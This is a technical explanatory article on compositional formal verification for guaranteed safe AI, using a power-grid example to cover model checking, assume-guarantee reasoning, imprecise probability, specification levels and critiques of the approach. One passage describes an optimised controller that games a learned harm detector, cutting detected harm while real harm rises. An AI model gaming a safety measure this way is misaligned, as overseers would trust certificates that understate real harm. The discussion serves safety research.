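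3. Wire these small MDPs together, treat the result as a new part, and repeat.

The inner approximations give a lower bound on the best probability for the whole system, and the outer ones give an upper bound. The program extends the model checker Storm. The tests had limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory and used a robot that moves through rooms. The times below for analysis by parts are for the finer of two precision settings.

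| Layout | States | Whole model | By parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 10 large rooms | 110,000 | 1 s | 22 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 22 s |
| 100 × 100 large rooms, one-way doors | 110 million | out of memory | 32 s |
| 250 × 250 large rooms, one-way doors | 660 million | out of memory | 141 s |
| 100 × 100 small rooms, two-way doors | 850,000 | 19 s | over 15 min |
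| 200 × 200 small rooms, two-way doors | 3.4 million | 145 s | over 15 min |

The method fails on models with two-way doors, even though those models are small. A room with four exits has trade-offs in four dimensions, and the algorithm struggles with more than three. So the number of connections between parts can matter more than the number of states, and the method may also struggle with a power network that has many lines between regions.

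Loops can also magnify small errors. In one of the paper's examples, a run leaves a part by the desired exit with probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and loops back with probability 0.99. Once the loop is closed, the bounds become 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. The grid's loop multiplies errors in the blackout probability by ten in the same way. On one benchmark with 330 million states, the coarser setting finished in 46 seconds with an error of 1, which gives no information. The finer setting took 88 seconds and reduced the error to 0.0007.

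Later work avoids calculating whole curves in advance. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) runs value iteration across the parts and stores results for each one, which can help with weights the program hasn't tried before. It also gives two stopping rules that keep the final bounds valid. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) covers the claim that a run returns to a goal infinitely often with probability 1. The 2024 paper leaves deadlines and full temporal logic to future work, so its method can't check the cautious operator's nested 24-hour formula.

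All these programs work on parts that run one after another, with one part active at a time. The 20 substations all run at once, and each can affect its neighbours every hour, so the existing programs don't solve the substation problem. Watanabe and colleagues say their method suits sequences of tasks better than systems running side by side, which they believe would need a much richer record.

### ARIA's proposal: systems, specifications and proofs

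In March 2024, shortly before its call for proposals on languages, ARIA held a two-day meeting in Birmingham to find research problems for the new language. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) records an "emerging consensus" on the language's structure. Systems and specifications would form two double categories, both would take their meaning from something like spans, and proofs would be maps between spans. The participants had not yet proved that this structure works.

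A span connects two interfaces through a set of behaviours and two functions, one giving each behaviour's value at the left interface and the other its value at the right. For one visit to the strained part, the behaviours are "recovers", "shuts down" and "blacks out". The left interface has the single value "strained". The right one has the values "power on", for "recovers", and "power off", for the other two. Two spans combine by pairing behaviours that agree at the shared interface. Suppose a hospital runs normally when the power is on, and its generator either starts or fails when the power is off. The combined span has five behaviours, one with the power on and four with it off.

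A specification can also be a span, whose behaviours are the permitted ones. A proof is then a function that sends every behaviour of the system to a permitted behaviour that looks the same at both interfaces. Suppose the specification permits "keeps power" and "planned loss of power". The function can send a blackout to "planned loss of power", because both look like "power off", so the blackout passes. To prevent this, the interface needs separate values for "safely off" and "blacked out". No permitted behaviour then matches a blackout, so no proof exists for a system that can black out.

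This arrangement is attractive because proofs combine in the same way as systems. If the strained part and the hospital each have a map to their own specification, the combined system automatically has a map to the combined specification. The engineers then only have to show that the combined specification implies the properties they want the whole system to have.

Probabilities are harder to include. ARIA mentions giving spans weights from a quantale, an ordered set whose members can be multiplied and in which every collection has a least upper bound. The obvious candidate is the numbers from 0 to 1 with ordinary multiplication, but a quantale combines alternatives by taking their least upper bound, here the largest weight, while probabilities must be added. The ways for the grid to black out have probabilities 0.01, 0.009, 0.0081 and so on. These sum to a lifetime risk of 0.1, but this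 quantale would give 0.01. Participants at the meeting discussed whether a suitable quantale exists and left the question open.

A useful definition of proof also has to add the weights of all behaviours that map to the same permitted behaviour. Otherwise, if two causes of a blackout each have probability 0.015 and the limit is 0.02, a map that compares them with the limit one at a time would accept both, even though their total is 0.03.

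A double category has two kinds of morphism between its objects, and squares that relate them. In the double category of systems, the objects are interfaces, one kind of morphism is an open system, and the other translates one interface into another. A square relates a system to a simplified version of it, with translations that match at the interfaces. For example, a detailed grid might distinguish strain caused by heat from strain caused by cold. If both have the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, merging them gives a square from the detailed grid to the original one. Merging the mild and severe strain of the earlier example doesn't give a square, because their blackout risks differ, so the merged state would have the wrong risk for both.

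Double categories therefore let engineers wire systems together and simplify them in the same framework, and the rules guarantee the same result whichever they do first. This would be useful for a shared model of a national grid, where different teams work at different levels of detail.

### Two regions that are safe only apart

Any such language must handle parts that are safe alone but unsafe together. Suppose two regions share a power line, and let x and y be their deviations from the target frequency, scaled so that values from −1 to 1 are safe. Each region's controller halves that region's deviation every minute, but its corrections disturb the other region. After one minute, the deviations are 0.5x + 0.8y and 0.5y + 0.8x.

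Each region alone is safe because its deviation only shrinks. When the line connects them and both start at 0.1, the deviations grow by 30% a minute and leave the safe range after nine minutes. The claims "the first region is safe" and "the second region is safe" are both true of the separate regions, but they depend on the unstated assumption that nothing comes in over the line.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985, writes that assumption down. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a paper that ARIA funded, express the method in category theory. In the basic version, a component is a Moore machine, whose state determines its output and whose state and input determine its next state. Each component has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and it must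 pass two checks:

- From a safe state, any input that satisfies the assumption leads to another safe state.
- In a safe state, the output satisfies the guarantee.

The wiring has to pass two checks of its own:

- The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.
- The components' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole.

If all these checks succeed, the whole system stays safe. In the example, the first region can tolerate a y between −0.625 and 0.625, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. Both regions pass with this assumption. But each guarantees only that its deviation stays between −1 and 1, which doesn't imply the other's assumption, so the wiring check fails. If the line is weaker and the factor is 0.4 instead of 0.8, each region can tolerate deviations up to 1.25. The guarantees then imply the assumptions, so the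 connected grid is safe.

Each region relies on the other's guarantee, but the argument avoids circularity by moving forward in time. Safe states now give acceptable outputs now, which lead to safe states a minute later. This works because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If each region's output could depend on the other's at the same instant, two false guarantees could each be used to justify the other.

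A good design can fail the wiring check because a component's guarantee is looser than it needs to be. Suppose the factor is 0.1 for disturbances to the first region and 0.8 for disturbances to the second. The second region still requires x to stay within 0.625, but the first guarantees only 1. If the first region starts within 0.6, though, its next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, so it can guarantee 0.6, and the wiring passes with the same components. Finding such guarantees is the hard part for a large system. According to Watanabe and colleagues, an earlier assume-guarantee method for probabilistic systems running in parallel can't always find them automatically.

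For the 20 substations, the method needs only 20 small checks and a check of the wiring. In the basic version, the guarantees are either true or false. Capucci and Myers extend the method to systems with random transitions, including POMDPs, by letting the user choose how a claim about states becomes a claim about distributions. This works well for "safe with probability 1" but not for "safe with probability at least 0.99", because two independent regions that each meet the 0.99 bound are both safe with probability as low as 0.9801. Over 24 hours, an hourly bound of 0.99 for one region falls to 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79. Any rule for probability limits therefore has to add up the risk across components and hours, and it can't assume independence when the regions share a cause of failure.

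### What the new results add

The work of Capucci and Myers matches the 2024 proposal in several respects. It treats machines and wiring diagrams as lenses, which are pairs of functions that carry outputs outward and inputs inward, and are a special kind of span. Certified systems form a layer above the uncertified ones, and wiring certified parts together in this layer gives a certified whole. A second rule transfers certificates from a simplified system to a detailed one. For example, if the grid with a single kind of strain has a certificate, so does the grid that separates heat from cold. But the specifications are much narrower than the proposal intended, because in the basic version they can express only that a system stays within its safe states.

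A numerical version for systems of differential equations uses Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from equilibrium and are 0 only there. Suppose the first region's deviation, x, changes at the rate −x + cy and the second's, y, at the rate −y + cx, where c is the strength of the line. The first region's Lyapunov function can be x², which changes at the rate −2x² + 2cxy. Adding x² to this rate gives c²y² − (x − cy)², which is never more than c²y². The certificate therefore guarantees that x² falls whenever it is larger than c²y². The term c²y² serves as the assumption, now as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no condition.

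Adding the certificates for the two regions shows that the total x² + y² changes at a rate of at most −1 + c² times its size. Capucci and Myers use "slack" for the decay that the wiring uses up, which here is c² times the total. The connected system is stable if c² < 1, because some decay then remains. With c = 0.5, the total shrinks at a rate of at least 75% of its size. With c = 1.2, each region still has a valid certificate, but the slack is 1.44 times the total, so the check fails. The system is in fact unstable, since two equal deviations would grow without limit. When one wiring diagram sits inside another, their slacks add up.

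The certificates must also be scaled correctly relative to each other. Suppose the first region affects the second with strength 5, but the second does not affect the first. This system is stable, but the functions x² and y² give a slack of 25 times the total and fail the check. Using y²/100 for the second region cuts the slack to 0.25 times the total, and the check passes. Rescaling can't make the two-way line with c = 1.2 pass, because reducing one region's slack increases the other's. An engineer who certifies a component without knowing its neighbours may therefore have to rescale the certificate later, though in the one-way example they would not have to search for a new one.

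The paper's example of one system feeding another seems to have a misprint. It requires the slack, applied to the first system's guarantee, to cover the first system's assumption, which concerns a different wire. The slack has to cover the second system's assumption instead.

The 2026 paper builds on a general theory of systems that Sophie Libkind and Myers published in 2025. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), which cites Dalrymple's programme thesis, treats systems with several possible behaviours. This work develops the mathematics of a language, but an engineer can't yet use it to write a grid specification and run a checker. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work. They also plan to replace the safe sets and Lyapunov functions with supermartingale certificates, which could bring in temporal-logic claims and probability limits.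 Such a certificate would have to split a limit for the whole network, such as 3%, into a share of the risk for each substation.

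## Combining unknown probabilities without losing how they are linked

Building a system from parts gets harder when the engineers know some probabilities only within ranges, because one unknown condition can affect several of them. Suppose a strained grid blacks out with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02 and recovers with a probability between 0.88 and 0.92. Its lifetime blackout risk is the blackout probability divided by 1 minus the recovery probability, which gives these values at the ends of the ranges:

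| Recovery probability | Blackout probability | Lifetime blackout risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.167 |
| 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

If the two probabilities vary independently, the risk is between 0.042 and 0.25, so nobody can guarantee a limit of 0.2. Suppose instead that as the temperature rises, the blackout probability rises steadily from 0.005 to 0.02 and the recovery probability falls from 0.92 to 0.88. Then only the two middle rows can occur as extremes, so the risk is between 0.0625 and 0.167 and the limit holds. Over a single day, the link between the probabilities makes almost no difference.

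For this one state, an engineer can keep the link by giving the verifier a line of distributions instead of two intervals. That doesn't help when the same weather affects another part of the system. Suppose a hospital has a generator that fails to start with probability 0.05 in hot weather and 0.20 in cold weather, which thickens its fuel. The hospital loses power if the grid blacks out and the generator fails. The probability of this is 0.167 × 0.05 = 0.008 in hot weather and 0.0625 × 0.20 = 0.0125 in cold weather. If the verifier has only a separate range for each part, the worst case is 0.167 × 0.20 = 0.033, which combines the grid's hot-weather probability with the generator's cold-weather probability. A language for world models needs a way to record that both parts have the same weather.

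### Chance and choice in one program

In its 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple's programme asked for world models that combine chance with nondeterminism, meaning choices with no assigned probabilities. It also asked for partiality, which ARIA explained to applicants as the possibility that a program gives no result, for instance because it never stops or reaches a contradiction.

Computer scientists often use monads to define what such programs mean. For any set X of results, a monad T provides a set T(X) of possible meanings for programs that return a result in X. It also provides one operation that turns a value into a program that returns it, and another that runs a program and passes its result to a second program. The monad laws require that adding a step that only returns its input changes nothing, and that the grouping of three successive steps doesn't matter.

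In the monad for chance, T(X) contains probability distributions over X, so a strained hour in the original grid means its row of the transition table. In the monad for choice, T(X) contains non-empty subsets of X, so the same hour means "normal, shutdown or blackout".

Sets of distributions seem a natural way to combine the two. To use them, the language needs a rule that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. The rule must also agree with the operations of both monads, which makes it a distributive law. *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (2020) restates the known result that a distributive law is sufficient to make the combination a monad.

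Varacca and Winskel (2006), in *Distributing probability over non-determinism*, concluded that the usual monads for chance and choice do not combine well. The obvious rule for combining them picks one member from the set of options that follows each random outcome. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and then, whatever the coin shows, makes an unexplained choice between "on" and "off". The coin is irrelevant, so the possible distributions should be "certainly on" and "certainly off". But the rule can pick "on" after heads and "off" after tails, which adds a third distribution, "on with probability 1/2".

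The rule therefore breaks the principle that a coin toss between A and A is the same as A. A 1957 theorem shows that when operations act on sets member by member, an equation remains true for sets only if each variable appears at most once on each side. Here A appears twice on one side. Varacca and Winskel prove that no other rule gives a distributive law either. Their proof covers finite weightings, whose weights need not add up to 1.

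Their own solution changes the monad for chance so that it keeps a separate entry for each result of a coin toss, even when both results lead to the same outcome. A program that tosses a coin and ignores the result then has a different meaning from one that never tosses it, so some familiar laws of probability no longer hold. Tix and Mislove had independently changed the sets instead, allowing only convex ones. A choice between "on" and "off" then already includes every probability of "on", so the extra coin toss adds nothing. For probabilities, these convex sets are credal sets.

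### Why the order of steps matters

Convex sets give a monad, but Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, point out that reordering independent steps can change a program's meaning. Their example uses three coloured outcomes, but it works the same way with two power lines. A fair coin decides whether the north or the south line carries the load, and an unexplained choice decides whether the protection equipment is good or bad. If the equipment is good, customers get their electricity, and if it is bad, the line carrying the load fails.

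Suppose the program chooses between good and bad equipment before it tosses the coin. With good equipment, no line fails. With bad equipment, each line fails with probability 1/2. In every mixture of these two cases, the north and south lines are equally likely to fail. If the program tosses the coin first, the convex-set monad lets the choice depend on the result. The equipment could be bad after heads and good after tails, so the north line could fail with probability 1/2 and the south line never. A requirement that the north line be no more likely to fail than the south line holds for the first program but not for the second.

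If two steps in a program don't use each other's results, programmers expect to be able to swap them. A monad that always allows this is called commutative. The monads for chance and choice are each commutative, but the monad of convex sets is not.

Liell-Cock and Staton show that the trouble goes beyond convex sets. They want a language in which programmers can swap independent steps, delete steps whose results nobody uses, and move a step that occurs in both branches of an "if" to just before it. Without further information, these rules turn one shared piece of equipment into two separate ones:

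1. Start with the program that chooses the equipment and then tosses the coin.
2. Swap the two steps, then move the choice into both branches of the coin toss.
3. Call the result x in the heads branch and y in the tails branch, which is only a change of label.
4. Add an unused choice of y to the heads branch and an unused choice of x to the tails branch.
5. Both branches now choose x and y, so move both choices back in front of the coin toss.

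The final program makes two separate choices, one for each line, although every step looked harmless. The problem gets worse if we add the plausible rule that a choice between A and B is the same as a choice between B and A. An unexplained choice is then the same as a fair coin toss. To show this, we can add an unused coin toss before the choice and reverse the options after tails. If we then move the choice before the toss, the result is a fair toss between A and B whichever option the choice selects.

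### Giving each unknown a name

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by attaching a name to each unexplained choice. Two choices always have the same result if they share a name, but can differ otherwise. A program's meaning is then a table with one ordinary distribution over the program's results for each setting of the names. Formally, this table is a function from 2^A to D(X), where A is the set of names in the program, 2^A is the set of all ways to answer "yes" or "no" for each name, and D(X) is the set of distributions over the results.

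With separate names for the equipment on the two lines, the table has four rows:

| Equipment on north and south lines | No failure | North line fails | South line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| good, bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad, good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| bad, bad | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one shared name, only the first and last rows remain. The credal set is the set of all weighted averages of the rows, so engineers can still compute upper and lower probabilities at the end.

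The set of names is the program's grade, and a monad that tracks such labels is a graded monad. When two programs with different names run one after the other, the combined program's grade contains the names of both. The paradoxical derivation now fails at its last steps because calling a result y instead of x doesn't change the name of the choice that produced it. Both branches still refer to the same equipment.

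The first of two theorems supporting this approach is that combining named programs and then calculating the credal set never gives a larger set than combining the credal sets directly. For the two coin tosses with biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum probability of different results is 0.52 with separate names, but 0.6 with convex sets, because they allow the second bias to depend on the first result.

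By the second theorem, a compositional language cannot discard any more of the table. If two programs have different tables for the same names, there is a larger program whose credal set depends on which of the two it contains, even if the two have the same credal set on their own. For example, the larger program can toss a coin, run the original program after heads, and report the setting of the names after tails.

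A smaller set is better only if the unknown can't react to earlier events. Weather doesn't depend on which line carries the load, but a saboteur might watch the coin toss and damage the equipment on that line, in which case the larger set is correct. An engineer can still describe the saboteur with names by giving a separate name to his choice in each situation he can observe, but this requires more names.

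### Computing credal sets in a programming language

ARIA's report on the March 2024 Birmingham meeting discussed named unknowns but left open how to implement the names and whether they would be useful in practice. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) answers the first question with IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. The names appear in a program's type, which the compiler checks before the program runs.

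IMP uses a method that other languages already use for ordinary probabilities. It translates each possible result into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. Some questions are about coin tosses with known probabilities and others are about named choices. IMP calculates the probability of a result by weighting each coin-toss branch by its probability. Named choices have no fixed probability, so IMP repeats the calculation for every setting of those choices and reports the lowest and highest probabilities.

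These settings are enough because the overall probability changes linearly with the probability of each named choice when the others stay fixed. It therefore reaches its highest and lowest values when every choice is certain to go one way or the other.

In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. With a separate name for each move, there are four settings, and the probability of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81. The same calculation can also show that an unknown doesn't affect the result. In the Monty Hall game, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. The host's preference when he could open either door is unknown, but IMP computes that switching wins with probability exactly 2/3 whatever he prefers.

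IMP also accounts for evidence by updating the distribution for each setting separately. Suppose a family has a human child, who is a boy with probability 1/2, and an alien child, about whom nobody knows anything. Given that at least one child is a boy, the probability that both are boys is between 0 and 1/2. This update rule can cause a change of plan on Ellsberg's urn, so IMP is better suited to checking a policy in advance than to revising plans during a run.

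For the grid and the hospital, a program needs one choice named "weather" and a few coin tosses whose probabilities depend on it. The program then has two settings, and the highest probability that the hospital loses power is 0.0125. Naming the weather at the grid and at the generator separately would give four settings and raise that probability to 0.033. The grid's lifetime risks of 0.0625 and 0.167 would have to come from outside the program. IMP can repeat a step a fixed number of times, but the theory does not yet cover loops that can make an unlimited number of unknown choices.

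The compiler rejects a program that makes two choices with the same name in succession, because the second could either repeat the first result or be a new draw with the same unknown odds. The programmer must either reuse the first result or give the second choice a new name. For example, a day of constant weather needs one choice whose result applies to all 24 hours, while weather that can change every hour needs 24 separately named choices.

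### The number of settings

A program with n named yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ settings, so each new name doubles the work. Weather that changes hourly needs 24 names for a day, which gives about 16.8 million settings. Robust value iteration would need only 24 rounds for the grid alone. Twenty substations with separate conditions in every hour would need 480 names, which gives more than 10¹⁴⁴ settings. If all the substations have the same weather, 24 names are enough, so recording a link can reduce the work as well as narrow the range.

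No general method is likely to avoid this growth and still give exact bounds. Liell-Cock and Staton note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They offer two faster methods that reuse the same diagrams.

The interval method replaces each unknown weight with the interval from 0 to 1 and works through the diagram once. The resulting range always contains the true one, but it can be much wider. In the power line example, if a failure of the north line scores 10 and a failure of the south line scores −10, the expected score with shared equipment is 0, but the interval method gives a range from −5 to 5. In the hospital example, the method allows hot and cold weather to both have probability 1 at the same time. Its upper bound is therefore 0.0083 + 0.0125 = 0.0208, so it can't prove a limit of 0.02, even though that limit holds.

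The other method is gradient descent. It starts with even odds for each unknown, calculates how changing the odds would affect the result, and moves them in the direction that makes the result worse. When there are many unknowns, this takes far fewer calculations than trying every setting, but the search can stop at a setting that isn't the worst one.

An example in the paper shows why this matters for safety. A robot tries to cross a road in two moves. Each move takes it forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If it doesn't go forward, it goes backward with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is. It scores 10 for reaching the other side and −10 for ending in the middle. Liell-Cock and Staton report a worst expected score of 4.5, with forward probabilities of 0.8 on the first move and 0.5 on the second. But the robot then reaches the other side with probability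 0.4, so its expected score cannot be above 4. Under the paper's definitions, the expected score for that setting is −1. The worst expected score is −2.5, when both forward probabilities are 0.5 and the robot never moves backward.

The mistake may be in the printed example rather than the library, but trying all 16 settings would have revealed it either way. Gradient descent is useful for finding violations, since a single calculation can confirm that a particular setting breaks a limit, but it can't show that a limit holds. That requires the interval method, a check of every setting, or some other proof that covers them all.

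The published timing test is small, using versions of Ellsberg's urn with up to 15 colours, which have at most 13 unknown choices and 8,192 settings. The gradient method remained accurate up to 9 colours, or 7 unknown choices. Liell-Cock and Staton say performance wasn't their main aim and expect better diagrams to reduce the running times. They also credit a rival language, noDice, with state-of-the-art algorithms, but its unknown choices have no names, so programmers can't safely reorder them. IMP handles only discrete probabilities, and none of its published examples is anything like a network of 20 substations. ARIA's question about practical benefit therefore remains open for large world models.

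### When a link is wrong

A named choice between "hot" and "cold" describes weather that is one or the other with unknown odds. If the temperature can also lie in between, checking only the two ends may miss the worst case, as it did for the relay with an unknown sensitivity. Suppose the grid's blackout and recovery probabilities and the generator's failure probability all change linearly with temperature. The hospital's risk then peaks at 0.016, about a third of the way from cold to hot. A program with only "hot" and "cold" would give a risk of 0.0125, which would wrongly appear to be within a limit of 0.015. A choice among eleven evenly spaced temperatures would find the higher risk, but representing eleven values takes four yes-or-no names.

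The direction of a link can also be wrong. Suppose the power company brings in extra repair crews on hot days, so that recovery is most likely when blackouts are most likely. The grid's lifetime risk could then be as high as 0.25, but a program with the original link would report at most 0.167 and wrongly conclude that the grid meets the limit of 0.2. Independent ranges would have given the correct upper bound of 0.25. A false link can make a verifier accept a dangerous system, while omitting a real one only makes it too cautious. Engineers should therefore treat ranges as independent until they have evidence for a link, such as records of blackouts and recoveries at different temperatures.

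## The graded levels in the 2024 framework, and whether people can audit a formula

A specification's language determines what it can express, but its quality also depends on who wrote and checked it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a specification from level 0 to level 7. They order the levels by how much safety each approach would give "if successfully implemented", so a high level is not evidence that a particular specification is good.

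### What the scales grade

At level 0 there is no safety specification, and at level 7 the specification covers everything people might want in every context. For a system like the power grid, the important distinctions are in the middle of the scale:

- A level 3 specification is exact but narrow.
- A level 4 specification covers more kinds of harm by using learned predicates. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in a state, like the label "blackout" in PCTL. For a learned predicate, a machine-learning model trained on examples decides whether the condition is true.
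- A level 5 specification requires an audit by humans.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade world models and verifiers. The scale for world models runs from level 0, which has no explicit model, to level 5, which has guarantees that hold in every possible world. Learned simulators and models audited by experts fall in between. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and its lower levels are forms of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

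*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a blog post by a co-author of the framework, explains why level 8 matters. At levels 6 and 7, a verifier's estimate approaches the right answer with more computing time, but there is no guarantee of how close it is at any given moment. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier proves a bound that is valid when the computation stops. Interval iteration gives such a bound, while ordinary value iteration guarantees only eventual convergence.

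A strong verifier can't make up for a weak specification. With a level 4 specification, even a perfect proof establishes only how often the learned predicate will be true in the model, not whether the predicate picks out the right states.

### One formula at three levels

The formula P≤0.03 [F≤24 blackout] can appear at level 3, 4 or 5 without changing a symbol.

| Level | What counts as a blackout | Who produced the specification |
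|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than half of customers lack power at a safe voltage | Engineers wrote the formula and the definition |
| 4 | A neural network classifies the state as a serious loss of power | Engineers wrote the formula and trained the network on past emergencies |
| 5 | An explicit list of conditions covers homes, hospitals and water pumps | An AI system wrote the formula and the definition, and human experts audited both |

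If all three definitions pick out the same state in the four-state model, the blackout risk is 0.0192 under each one, and the same certificate proves the limit. The formula is equally easy to check at every level.

The levels therefore differ in how much a specification covers, who or what produced it, and how people checked it, not in expressive power. If an engineer replaced this formula with the cautious operator's nested one, which distinguishes more grids, the specification would stay at the same level as long as its coverage, authorship and audit stayed the same. A comparison of two policies in HyperPCTL could also be an exact, narrow specification at level 3.

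A specification can rate well on one of these qualities and poorly on another. Suppose an AI system writes an exact specification that covers only transformer fires, and experts audit every line. Its coverage suggests level 3, but its audit suggests level 5. Another specification might cover every serious harm but rely on a detector that nobody has examined. A single number doesn't show these differences, and the formula itself doesn't contain this information, so an operator should report coverage, authorship and audit separately.

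### When a learned predicate is safer

Suppose a detector for serious harm misses 5% of real cases, and a verifier proves that the probability of detected harm is at most 0.03 a day. The probability of real harm is then at most 0.03/0.95, or about 0.0316 a day. This bound is only slightly higher, and the detector covers harms that nobody can define exactly.

This calculation assumes that the detector still misses only 5% of real harms when the new controller is running. If the controller changes which harms occur, the detector can miss a larger share of them.

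| Share of real harms missed | Highest probability of real harm when detected harm is at most 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0316 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 97% | 1.00 |

The controller can cause undetected harm without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose 95% of past emergencies were sudden blackouts, which the detector recognises, and the other 5% were periods of low voltage that damaged medical equipment, which it misses. A controller that lowers the voltage whenever the grid is strained could prevent most sudden blackouts but cause so many more low-voltage emergencies that real harm rises while detected harm falls. A program searching for policies with little detected harm would favour such a controller.

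The exact definition at level 3 includes low voltage but leaves out local faults that affect fewer than half of customers. Suppose those faults cause serious harm with probability 0.02 a day and the controller can't influence them. If the harms that the exact definition covers are limited to 0.03, the total is limited to 0.05. A learned specification whose detector also covers local faults gives a lower limit of 0.0316 if the detector works as expected, but allows a probability of 0.30 if it misses 90% of harms. If these are the only two possibilities, and each limit is reached, the learned specification is safer on average only when the chance that the detector misses 90% of harms is below about 7%.

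Engineers can combine the two specifications by requiring that exactly defined harms and detected harms each have a probability of at most 0.03. The total probability of harm is then at most 0.0316 if the detector works and at most 0.05 if it fails completely. This combination still relies partly on a learned predicate, but it is safer than either specification alone.

The controller could also exploit the exact definition if it could split one large blackout into many small ones. An engineer can find that loophole by reading the words "more than half of customers", whereas finding a similar loophole in a neural network usually takes testing.

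In one such test, people examine simulated days on which the detector found no harm. If 3,000 randomly chosen days of this kind contain no real harm, the engineers can be 95% confident that harm occurs on fewer than one in 1,000 such days. Combined with the limit of 0.03 on the probability of detected harm, this limits the probability of real harm to about 0.031. The test requires reviewers who can recognise the harm, and a controller with a different policy needs a new sample.

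### Goodhart's law and objections to specifications

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody tries to optimise it. For example, the detector's 5% error rate came from a grid that nobody was optimising against the detector, so the rate may not hold when somebody is.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this pressure with a specification that a system can satisfy completely, but this is not enough when the controller also has to deliver electricity. Suppose one policy delivers 100 units with detected harm of 0.03, and another delivers 110 units with detected harm of 0.02 because most of its damage comes from low voltage. A program that maximises electricity within the safety limit will choose the second policy. If the program instead accepts any policy that delivers at least 100 units, it no longer favours the second, but it may still happen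 to choose it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats Goodhart's law as part of a wider gap between what people intend and what they specify. It argues that a safety specification can be much more modest than a full account of human preferences. The specification can list the parts of the state space that a system must avoid, and a separate one can describe the task. In the post's biology example, a program could check whether any protein in a virus might help it enter human cells. Rejecting every virus with such a protein would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which the post describes as an acceptable drawback of a cautious rule.

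The post also suggests specifying recoverability instead of safety. An advanced controller may act freely as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead. For the grid, the backup could order a shutdown. This makes the proof easier and the specification problem smaller, but somebody still has to decide whether a shutdown is safe, and it would not be safe for a hospital without a generator.

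The post quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world because this would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. Sets of distributions only partly answer this objection, because the set might exclude the true distribution, and a specification can't forbid a harm that its vocabulary can't describe.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable, and it recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a comment on the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. He called the claim that they will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties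 "risible". Another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology, since the post says the approach is meant for systems that may be able to do this.

The post's best answer is to restrict what the system can communicate. If a proof shows that only one solution meets the specification, the system can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical specifications are that tight. If a million grid policies meet the limit on blackouts, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits. That is too little for a persuasive speech, but a detailed engineering design can carry much more. The psychological objection therefore seems right for general-purpose assistants and much weaker for a controller that only sets switches.

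In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem around without solving it. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong. He mainly criticises the world model, but his argument also applies to specifications, because engineers need a list of threats before they can write a formula that excludes them. A formula adds to that list only if a verifier can use it to find a failure the engineers would otherwise have missed.

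Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that DNA synthesis machines and drones don't come with proofs that they can't cause harm. He argues that such proofs would be so valuable that we would already have some if they were remotely practical. Their absence is good evidence that they have been too hard or too expensive so far, but weaker evidence about the future, because AI systems are making proofs much easier to produce. However, Dickson expects modelling and specification to remain the harder part, and easier proofs do little to help with that.

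### Experiments on human audit

The framework ranks human audit above learned predicates, but its qualifier assumes that the audit succeeds. The most direct evidence on whether people can audit a formula comes from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), which tested people on signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how measured quantities, such as position or voltage, change over time.

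The 62 participants saw a small board for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. To win, the blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into the red team, which never moved. Each participant judged 30 of 60 possible cases and chose between three answers:

- The specification is valid.
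- It is invalid because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid because some plan meets it and still loses.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The test was slightly harder than a yes-or-no audit, because participants who spotted an invalid specification but chose the wrong reason got no credit. Even so, this is a poor result for specifications of only 17 to 49 symbols.

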